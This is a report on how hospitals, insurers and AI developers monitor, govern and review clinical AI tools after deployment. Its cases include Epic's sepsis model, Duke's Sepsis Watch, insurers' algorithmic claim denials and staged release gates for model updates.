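Each output needs a record of the model version, the alert threshold and the time. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether misses increased because the software changed or because the patients did. Published research often lacks these details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial tools that analyse eye images and found that only 35 adequately reported the version.

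Checks on incoming data give the earliest warning because they don't depend on diagnoses. Suppose a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 1 becomes 88, so to a model that expects the old unit, every patient appears to have severe kidney failure. A check on the average value would catch this within hours. Similar checks can detect missing fields, a new scanner or a sudden change in patients' ages.

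Input checks can raise false alarms and miss real problems. The data may change without affecting accuracy, and accuracy may fall because doctors have changed how they treat a disease, even though the inputs look the same. The checks can help the hospital decide where to look, but it still needs outcomes to know whether patients are at risk.

Alert volume can also be monitored without diagnoses. If alerts suddenly double, the cause may be a faulty input or an outbreak. If they stop, the images may no longer be reaching the server. One monitoring project in El Arab and colleagues' review tracked image-routing failures as well as the tool's own errors, and staff responded by changing the routing rules and sometimes replacing the model.

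Calibration can deteriorate while the AUC stays the same. If a model starts doubling every patient's estimated risk, the AUC does not change because the patients are still ranked in the same order. But patients whose true risk is 15 percent now reach an alert threshold of 30 percent. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, which examines AI for antibiotic resistance, argues that a model without reported calibration can't support decisions that depend on the exact probability. Such a model could still rank patients for review. The paper also argues that hospitals should call a model they do not monitor "unmonitored" rather than "stable".

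An overall figure can also hide poor results in one group. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients with bleeds belong to a minority group. The tool catches 164 of the other 180 bleeds (91 percent) but only 12 of the 20 in this group (60 percent). Overall sensitivity is 88 percent, and the 24 misses are within one standard deviation of the usual 20. But in the minority group, the tool misses eight bleeds instead of the expected two, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

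The more groups a hospital checks, the more false alarms it gets. If it checks 20 groups every month and investigates any result that would occur by chance 5 percent of the time or less, it will investigate about one harmless result a month. The hospital could wait to see whether a pattern persists before restricting the tool, unless the possible harm is too serious to delay.

### When should a signal stop the tool?

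Some variation in a tool's performance is normal. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 tool that kept an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks, though it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the quarters of that period. Without agreed limits, a committee could see a decline or a recovery in these figures, depending on which weeks it compared.

*High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance. A breach should lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, if patients may be at risk, a temporary suspension. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* similarly matches the response to the level of risk, from review and recalibration to withdrawal. Neither gives numbers that would suit every tool, but a hospital could use rules like these for the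 head CT tool:

| Signal | Response | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Scans from one machine stop arriving or change format | Restrict: switch the tool off for that machine until someone has tested a fix | The digital team and the radiologist in charge |
| 29 or more misses in a month (two standard deviations above normal) | Review the missed scans and look for a common cause | The clinical safety officer |
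| 33 or more misses in a month (three standard deviations) | Restrict the tool to scans on which it still works well, or suspend it if nobody can identify them | The clinical lead, the governance committee and the vendor |
| Many more misses than usual in one patient group | Restrict: stop using the tool for that group while the committee investigates | The clinical lead, the governance committee and the vendor |
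| A miss contributes to serious harm and could happen again | Suspend the tool at once | The clinical lead, the vendor and the authorities |

By chance alone, a tool working normally would reach 29 misses in a month about once every three years, and 33 about once every 30 years. A tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 75 percent would almost certainly reach both limits in the first month.

Even at 75 percent sensitivity, the tool moves 150 patients with bleeds up the queue each month, and suspending it would make them wait longer. The decision also depends on how the tool affects the other 50, whose bleeds it misses. If radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as they would without the tool, the main harm to those patients is delay. But if the missing flag makes radiologists less careful, as it seemed to in the small eye-tracking study of mammography, suspension is more urgent.

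### When treatment changes the score

Monitoring usually compares a prediction with what later happened to the patient. This works well for a bleed that is already on the scan, because the radiologist's response can't change whether it was there. It works much less well for a prediction about the future, since a doctor who acts on the prediction may change the outcome.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent half of these cases. The records then show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the model's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 40 to 20 percent, even though its alerts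 helped prevent the other 20 cases.

Someone who reads this as drift might retrain the model on the new records. The model would learn that such patients are fairly safe and stop flagging them, so they would miss the treatment that made them safe. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which showed that monitoring can avoid this kind of harmful retraining if it accounts for the feedback.

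The opposite error is more dangerous because a harmful model can appear to perform better than before. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the patients who benefited from it.

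With invented numbers, for 100 patients of each type:

| | Survive with slow-growing tumours | Survive with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The policy causes 20 additional deaths, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A dashboard that tracked only the AUC would make the deployment look successful.

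Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before deployment and while doctors use it to choose treatments, it is useless for those decisions. Suppose that before a hospital used the model, 30 percent of patients with a predicted heart attack risk of 30 percent had heart attacks. If 30 percent still do after doctors start treating such patients because of the prediction, the treatment has not lowered their risk.

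The proofs cover a simplified hospital with two types of patient and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or nobody. In that setting, a change in AUC shows whether the model did harm, if the analyst knows the earlier policy and how doctors use the prediction. On a real ward, doctors were already treating some patients, and the mix of patients may change at the same time as the treatment policy. Even then, an analyst who doesn't know whom the doctors treated can't tell whether a change in accuracy is good or bad.

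A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which treatment followed each alert and when. A silent trial gives the hospital a baseline that the model's alerts have not affected. *AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, a set of methods that use past records to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment rule. These estimates depend on records of why doctors treated some patients and not others. A randomised trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model gives the most reliable answer, but it is expensive.

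### When reviewers' mistakes become training data

A record of every time a clinician accepted or rejected an output contains the reviewers' errors as well as their corrections, which is a problem if the record is used as labels for retraining.

In the earlier worked example, 51 of the reviewer's 1,000 final decisions were wrong. The reviewer accepted 32 errors made by the tool and added 19 more. If a developer used these decisions as labels to train a new model, the 32 accepted errors would be especially harmful, because the model would learn to repeat them and they would count as correct predictions when checked against the records.

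Labels based only on clinicians' rejections could be much worse. In the study of ear images, a model trained on those labels would have learned a wrong diagnosis from 71 of 104 images.

The same problem can exist in a model's original labels. The kidney study counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had an operation. *The silent trial* acknowledges in its limitations section that the decision to operate may depend on families' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. If surgeons operate too often, an accurate model of their decisions will recommend too many operations.

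Overrides are still useful for choosing which cases to examine. For the head CT tool, the hospital could label disagreements using either a reading by radiologists who have not seen the AI's output or a follow-up scan. It should label a random sample of agreements the same way, to find AI errors that reviewers accepted. This costs more than copying the reviewers' decisions, but the labels also let the hospital measure how well its reviewers perform.

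### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a widely used clinical model involved a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used it at a time when few checked such tools themselves. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on about 38,000 University of Michigan hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

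The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold in the study, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it would have raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. El Arab and colleagues add that it was poorly calibrated. In Wong and colleagues' data, only about 12 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, so a doctor might have noticed the false alerts within a few shifts. The missed cases were harder to notice because about 95 percent of patients without an alert did not have sepsis.

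These results come from an old version of the model at one institution. In 2022, Epic reworked the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses the problem of models that work in one hospital but not another. However, it also makes each hospital's version slightly different, so a good result elsewhere is weaker evidence that the local version works.

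Hospitals that use machine learning are also more likely now to test their models for accuracy and bias. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 percent.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools?

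The same study reports that 58.1 percent of these hospitals evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them in 2024. This figure appears to count hospitals that did so for all or most of their models. In the underlying survey, about 79 percent did so for at least some of them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* is therefore probably too pessimistic in treating 58.1 percent as the share of hospitals that did any monitoring.

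Even so, the survey may overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. It relies on self-reports, and a hospital that checks a model once a year can truthfully say that it evaluates the model. Interviews in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that this happens. Most institutions used improvised methods. An informatics chief at a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The centre then settled on a check at least once a year. With annual checks, the faulty head CT tool could miss an extra 360 bleeds before the next check. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also describes monitoring in radiology as mostly manual and reactive.

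There is also little research on monitoring. El Arab and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical AI after development. They searched four databases up to February 2026 and screened 628 records, but only 18 studies qualified. Few of the 18 monitored a live system. The studies came mostly from rich countries, and radiology was overrepresented. In a separate review of 25 earlier reviews, El Arab and colleagues found that researchers consistently recommend monitoring but have not agreed on standard methods, on the thresholds that should trigger action, or on what to do when a tool crosses one.

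Neither review searched vendors' documents or regulators' databases systematically, so hospitals may do more than researchers have published. But AI use has grown much faster than this evidence. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70 percent of hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

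### Who checks the tool after an update?

An update can correct drift or introduce a new fault. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review every retrained model as a new product, manufacturers might leave known faults in place to avoid the delay. To avoid this, the FDA lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

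Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, the plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the head CT tool, a plan might allow the vendor to retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the new version, provided that sensitivity stays at or above 90 percent on a fixed set of test scans. A change that the plan does not cover, such as detecting strokes as well as bleeds, may need a new application.

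The manufacturer therefore has to recheck the model under the plan, but its tests may not include scans from a particular hospital's machines. FDA authorisation is also weak evidence that patients benefit. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, only three of which had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

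A change control plan does not help with models that never go through FDA review. Richwine and colleagues found that 55 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2025 had models they had developed themselves. For those models, the hospital has to do both the developer's tests and its own.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments assess the impact of any change to the scanner, the software or the model, and retest the tool where necessary before switching it back on. Each update should have a named approver and a rollback plan. Departments should investigate the cause of a problem before retraining the model, because a model retrained to cope with a faulty scanner may do worse once the scanner is repaired.

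A hospital could keep 200 scans with confirmed bleeds, including some that the tool missed, and run each new version on them. Suppose the old version finds 180 of the bleeds and the new one finds 182. These totals don't show that the new version finds eight bleeds the old one missed but misses six the old one found. If all six came from the same scanner, the hospital should keep the old version for that machine until the vendor finds out why the new one misses them.

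## What must a hospital or insurer provide for a reviewer's disagreement to count?

A radiologist who presses "disagree" on an AI tool's false flag corrects one report. For that to help later patients, someone at the hospital has to receive the disagreement, find out whether the radiologist was right, and have the power to change or stop the tool. An insurer's doctor who doubts an AI recommendation to refuse coverage may not even have time to open the patient's file.

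Seven organisational mechanisms address these problems. The examples are for the head CT tool.

| Mechanism | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | One senior radiologist answers for the tool and reads its monthly figures | Everyone assumes that someone else is watching |
| A committee with power to suspend | The radiology governance committee can switch the tool off the same day | The owner finds a fault but cannot stop the tool |
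| Paid time for review | The rota allows for the minutes that checking takes | Reviewers approve outputs they have not read |
| Training | Radiologists practise on scans that the tool got wrong | Reviewers do not know where the tool fails |
| A route for escalation | A trainee can take a dispute to a second senior radiologist | The reviewer gives way to someone more powerful |
| Incident reports without blame | Staff can admit that they accepted a wrong output | People hide the errors that would reveal a pattern |
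| Clear liability | Hospital policy and the vendor's contract say who answers for which kind of error | Reviewers accept outputs they doubt, to protect themselves |

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from case studies and interviews. One of the most detailed cases is a hospital that put a nurse between the software and the doctors.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Automatic warnings for deteriorating patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had caused alert fatigue and had not improved outcomes, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. So when the hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, it sent the tool's predictions to rapid response nurses, who care for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, instead of to the emergency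 doctors.

The nurse on duty carried a tablet that showed every emergency patient as a coloured card. A black card meant the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and a red card meant the model put the patient at high risk. For each black or red card, the nurse read the patient's record and phoned the senior emergency doctor. The doctor remained in the loop because the nurse moved a patient to the treatment list only if the doctor agreed that the patient probably had sepsis. The nurse then checked that the team took blood samples and gave antibiotics on time.

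On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. If reading the record and making the call took ten minutes per patient, that would be three and a half hours of nursing time a day. Duke planned for this workload by agreeing that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and it considered the number of alerts when it set the threshold.

Duke also had people over the loop, a committee of nurses, doctors and administrators who received weekly reports and approved changes to the software and the workflow. For example, the rapid response nurses at first phoned the nurse in charge of intake, who was supposed to pass the message on, but later phoned the bedside nurse directly.

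The committee had some weaknesses as a safeguard. The first of its four goals was to promote use of the app, which is hard to combine with deciding when to switch it off. Its weekly figures covered the patients who appeared in the app and their treatment, but not patients with sepsis whom the app had missed. One emergency doctor later recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

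### The work that nobody had planned

Before the machine learning system launched, rapid response nurses and emergency doctors had barely dealt with each other. Afterwards, nurses phoned senior doctors to suggest diagnoses for patients the nurses had not seen. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses had found their own ways to make the calls more welcome. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, asked whether it was a good time, and mentioned a detail from the record to show that they had read it.

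Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society, call this "repair work". They argue that a new AI system disrupts working relationships, which somebody has to repair before the system can function as intended. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, including the emotional labour of presenting risk scores tactfully to doctors who outranked them. Elish and Watkins add that organisations often overlook and undervalue it. A hospital that budgets only for software and training will leave it out. This evidence is detailed but narrow. An earlier paper on the project, Elish (2018), drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke.

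Some doctors wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient who looked well. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm.

The doctors could disagree with the model simply by saying no on the phone, but the nurses had no comparable way to disagree with the doctors. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that when doctors were not worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them." Another said it would be hard to press doctors for antibiotics when those doctors did not know the nurses or what they did.

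Deferring to the doctor is often sensible, because the doctor has seen the patient. But if the doctor is wrong, the model's warning and the nurse's judgement may both have no effect. An escalation route could let the nurse ask a second senior doctor to see the patient within half an hour, without having to convince the first one.

Doctors' objections changed how Duke used Sepsis Watch. They complained that the calls interrupted them and often told them nothing new. One had noticed that a call seemed to come about an hour after every order for blood cultures. This is plausible because the model's inputs included doctors' own actions, such as giving antibiotics. A doctor who acted on a suspicion of sepsis could therefore raise the patient's score and prompt a call about it. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

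### Did patients do better?

Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary results that Duke's programme manager presented at a conference in 2019. The share of patients with sepsis who received the full set of recommended tests and treatments rose from 28 percent between 2016 and autumn 2018 to 63 percent in the first months of Sepsis Watch.

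The size of this improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Sendak and colleagues report that between March and August 2018, just before the software launched, 51 percent of emergency patients with sepsis already received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The two measures probably differ, so 51 and 63 percent are not directly comparable. But care may have been improving before the launch, and an average going back to 2016 would hide this.

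HIMSS, a health technology association, credits the programme with a 31 percent reduction in sepsis mortality, on a page that promotes its own certification scheme and does not explain the calculation. The death rate can also fall because a hospital finds more mild cases of sepsis. Of the 1,377 patients in the 2018 baseline, 122 died, or 8.9 percent. If the hospital had diagnosed another 620 mild cases, none of them fatal, the rate would have been 31 percent lower with the same number of deaths.

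A study of a different sepsis model offers somewhat better evidence. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared results at two emergency departments before and after they introduced the model. Compliance with recommended treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points, and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported passing the warning to a doctor or other provider in about 55 percent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The nurses may have sped up treatment, but they may also have passed on warnings mainly about patients who looked ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

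Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on records of about 205,000 emergency department visits at Summa Health, another health system. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites, so the model still ranked patients well. Because the test used old records, it could not show whether nurses at Summa would make the calls or doctors would listen.

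### Who looks after a tool once it is running?

Many hospitals seem to have no equivalent of Duke's committee. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. That goes further than the finding, because a hospital may oversee a tool without a paper reporting it.

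*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* helps explain why a tool might have no owner. Most of its 21 interviewees knew that models deteriorate, but they were often unsure who should watch for it. A machine learning researcher doubted it was a researcher's job. Others suggested the hospital's IT department, but said its staff were too busy keeping existing systems running. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to sending every football player off the field except the goalkeeper.

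One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Clinicians may each notice a single odd result and dismiss it. Incident reports would collect these observations, but only if staff feel safe filing them and somebody reads them.

The study also suggests that hospitals may choose not to monitor AI, which it calls strategic ignorance, because courts do not always hold institutions liable for harm they claim not to have known about. The interviews support this only indirectly. Several people described a fear of being left behind in the race to adopt AI, but that fear would also lead hospitals to neglect monitoring without any intention to avoid liability.

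One interviewee proposed hospital laboratories as a model for AI accountability. Every certified hospital laboratory in the US must have a director who answers for its tests, including those the FDA has approved. The director can delegate the work, but inspectors know whom to ask. Another interviewee complained that trained engineers regularly left for better-paid jobs, so the hospital should make a post, not a particular person, responsible for AI and name a deputy.

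In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies, published guidance for hospitals on the responsible use of AI. It recommends a formal governance structure, local checks for risk and bias, continued monitoring, training suited to each role, and confidential reporting of safety incidents. The guidance is voluntary, but a reviewer who wants an owner or a reporting system can now cite it in support.

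Nong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Health Affairs* that in 2023, 61 percent of the US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. The survey of machine learning described earlier found similar figures for 2023 and an improvement in 2024. Neither survey shows whether a hospital that found a problem had anyone with the power to act on it.

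### Time and training that exist only on paper

A hospital can appoint an owner and a committee and still leave its reviewers without the time to review. In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024), an anthropologist draws on discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and on fieldwork in hospitals in six countries. She describes how managers buy AI to save time and so expect clinicians to work faster, which leaves clinicians less time to check the AI. The tool may also add tasks, such as filling in forms and dealing with false alarms.

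Training can also become a formality. A Dutch cardiologist told van Voorst that colleagues attended courses "to check off the checkbox" while thinking about the next patient in the waiting room. Van Voorst argues that short courses can't turn doctors into computing experts. Her paper is a commentary, and she does not report how many of the 121 held each view, so it shows how oversight can become a formality but not how often it does.

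Duke's experience suggests a more realistic aim for training. The nurses there thought that a good Sepsis Watch nurse needed clinical judgement, knowledge of sepsis and the confidence to speak to senior doctors, but not strong computer skills. Reviewers do need to know where the tool tends to fail, but they can learn that from examples. A hospital could pay for an hour of such practice every few months instead of a long course on how algorithms work.

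### When an insurer's doctor only signs

Health insurers make far more decisions and have a financial interest in refusing some requests. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes systems at large US insurers that may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, scan the rest for irregularities and approve them as a batch, and the system records a name and a time. The article comes from CureIS, a company with a commercial interest in how insurers manage their data, but journalists had already reported a similar practice.

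In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and set aside claims that did not match an approved list. A Cigna doctor then signed the refusals. According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

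At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. The doctors presumably had the formal authority to approve any of these claims, but they could not have used it without time to open the files.

Cigna replied that ProPublica had misrepresented PxDx. It said the software was a simple sorting tool without AI that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that reviews took place after patients had received care. The software may well have been that simple, but a doctor who does not read the file can't catch a simple tool's errors either. A refusal after care did not stop the treatment, though it could leave the patient with the bill.

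The second case concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimated how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the US government's insurance for older people. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, staff could not act on a larger disagreement with the algorithm without missing their target.

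Patients' families sued UnitedHealth the same month. They allege that it used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement and that the algorithm has an error rate of 90 percent. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. The 90 percent figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence about refusals that nobody challenged. The low appeal rate is worrying in itself, because it means that an insurer rarely hears about its mistakes.

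In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two proceed, including one for breach of contract, because the insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges ask whether the allegations would support a claim if true. Neither judge found that an algorithm had wrongly denied anyone care.

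A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The timing suggests a link, but the figures do not show how many of the additional refusals were wrong or whether nH Predict caused them.

### Laws that require a real decision

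Several US laws now address signatures of this kind. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, applies when an insurer refuses care as not medically necessary. As Knight summarises it, a medical director must review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The tool must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, rather than relying only on data about groups of patients.

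Both laws still allow software to gather records and recommend an outcome. They require a human decision for refusals, where an error is most likely to harm the patient, who may go without treatment as a result. Wrongly approving a request mainly costs the insurer money.

State insurance rules generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, so neither law would have protected the patients in the nH Predict case. Federal rules in force since 2024 do require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and have a suitable health professional review a refusal. State rules also do not cover many large employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

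A requirement for independent judgement also does not specify how long a reviewer must have. Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves the same gap for deployers. An insurer could give its medical directors one minute per file and claim that they had reviewed each one individually. Regulators could make this harder by asking how long reviewers spend on each case, what share of recommendations they reject, and whether those who reject many are penalised for it.

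Insurers also need to keep a record of what the reviewer saw. Knight argues that most insurers can show that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can reproduce the exact data, rules and recommendation from the day of the refusal. Without these, if a patient appeals months later, nobody can tell whether the reviewer ignored the evidence or never had it.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots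 misjudged what the aircraft was doing. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

Emergency doctors at Duke had a similar worry. Each call created evidence that someone had warned the doctor, and nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that when the calls began, some doctors asked whether a patient could sue them if they declined to treat and the patient then developed sepsis.

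Experiments partly support this worry. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, asked US adults to act as mock jurors in a fictional case where a patient sued a radiologist over a missed brain bleed. More of them sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected an AI tool's correct flag (about 73 percent) than when the radiologist had worked without AI (about 56 percent). When the AI had also missed the bleed, about 50 percent sided with the patient.

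When participants learned that half of the tool's flags were false alarms, the share who sided with the patient after a rejected flag fell to about 49 percent. The positive predictive value that a hospital calculates for its dashboard might therefore also help protect its radiologists in court. But the participants read a short description online, and a real jury would hear experts from both sides.

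The experiment also tested only half of Elish's idea, because it shows when people blame the radiologist but not whether they blame the radiologist more than the vendor or the hospital. Awad and colleagues (2020) made that comparison for cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. It is less clear whether people would judge a doctor and a hospital's software the same way, since a patient can also blame the hospital that chose the tool.

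A hospital can't control how juries think, but it can reduce the risk to its staff. It could promise in writing to defend clinicians who recorded reasonable grounds for accepting or rejecting an output, and negotiate a contract under which the vendor pays for defects in the software. Protection from blame should not cover negligence, such as a radiologist approving a hundred reports unread on a quiet afternoon. If the radiologist did so because the shift's workload was unmanageable, the fault is in the rota.

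### Can small hospitals afford this?

Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly the work of four people for a year, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. They warn that hospitals without Duke's in-house expertise may face further costs. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test their models locally. If every tool needed an owner, a committee and paid reviewers, poorer hospitals might have to go without tools that would help their patients.

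Much of Duke's effort went into building a new model and its infrastructure, which a hospital that buys a finished product does not have to repeat. Maintaining a tool takes far less work than developing one: an owner who spends half a day a week on it needs about 200 hours a year. The hospital would still need staff time for work such as the nurse's calls and weeks of meetings like those in which Duke's nurses and doctors learned to work together.

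Small hospitals could also share the work. A regional network could pool the results of ten hospitals that use the same tool and appoint one owner and one committee for all of them. Each hospital would still need a local contact who can switch the tool off.

Another proposal is for regulators or vendors to do the testing centrally, which would help but can't fully replace local checks. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 227,000 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.63 for the first version in Michigan, but performance varied considerably between institutions and the model raised many false alerts. If a certificate reported only an average, a small hospital would not know which end of the range to expect.

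A hospital that can't spare anyone to watch a tool could reasonably decide not to buy it if it offers only a small convenience. That choice is much less reasonable where the software does a job that nobody else can do, as in the Tanzanian clinics that screen for tuberculosis without a radiologist. There, the health ministry or the software's funder could pay one remote radiologist to oversee 20 clinics, with the authority to suspend the software at any of them.

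## How do AI developers decide when a model may be trained further, released or withdrawn?

A hospital that suspends a faulty AI tool usually has to wait for the developer to repair it. Only the developer can retrain the model, hold back the next version, or withdraw a faulty version from every customer at once. Sharma and colleagues write that oversight in AI development used to be mostly code review, design discussions and testing. Developers now also use approval gates, which can run from the training data to full release.

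### From training data to rollback

A cautious company updating a chatbot that many people ask about their health might set six gates. Companies divide the roles differently, though, and often merge steps.

| Gate | Who decides | On what data | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data lead | Records of where the data came from, and a second labelling of a random sample | The team relabels or drops the data before training |
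| Evaluation | Safety and product leads | Test results, compared with limits set in advance | The team retrains the model or abandons the update |
| Version registry | The release manager | A complete entry for the model, its data, settings, test results and approvers | Nobody can install the version |
| Shadow traffic | The engineering lead | The new version's answers to copies of real requests | The model goes back to evaluation |
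| Small release | Safety and product leads | Feedback, complaints and sampled conversations from 1 percent of users | Those users get the old version back |
| Full release | The manager on call | The same signals from all users | The company rolls back to the last good version |

The label audit can be simple. Suppose staff have marked 20,000 answers as safe or unsafe. A second person, who can't see the first label, marks a random 400 again and disagrees on 40. The disagreement rate for the whole set is then probably between 7 and 13 percent. If the company had set a limit of 5 percent, the data fail. The company needs to set the limit before anyone counts the disagreements, because a team about to start training can easily persuade itself that 10 percent is acceptable.

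Rollback depends on the version registry, a catalogue of model versions, because a company can return only to a version that it has kept and can identify.

Like a hospital's silent trial, shadow traffic hides the new model's output from users, so developers can't see how people would respond to it. This limitation is more serious for a chatbot, because a user's second message depends on the first reply. Developers can therefore use shadow traffic to compare single answers, but not to see how a long conversation would develop.

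A small release does show this, but it can miss rare harm. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, releasing an update to 1 percent of users covers about 10,000 of them. An update that causes serious harm in one of every 5,000 conversations would produce about two cases a day in this group, with a 14 percent chance of none on a given day. Someone would also have to recognise those cases among all the others.

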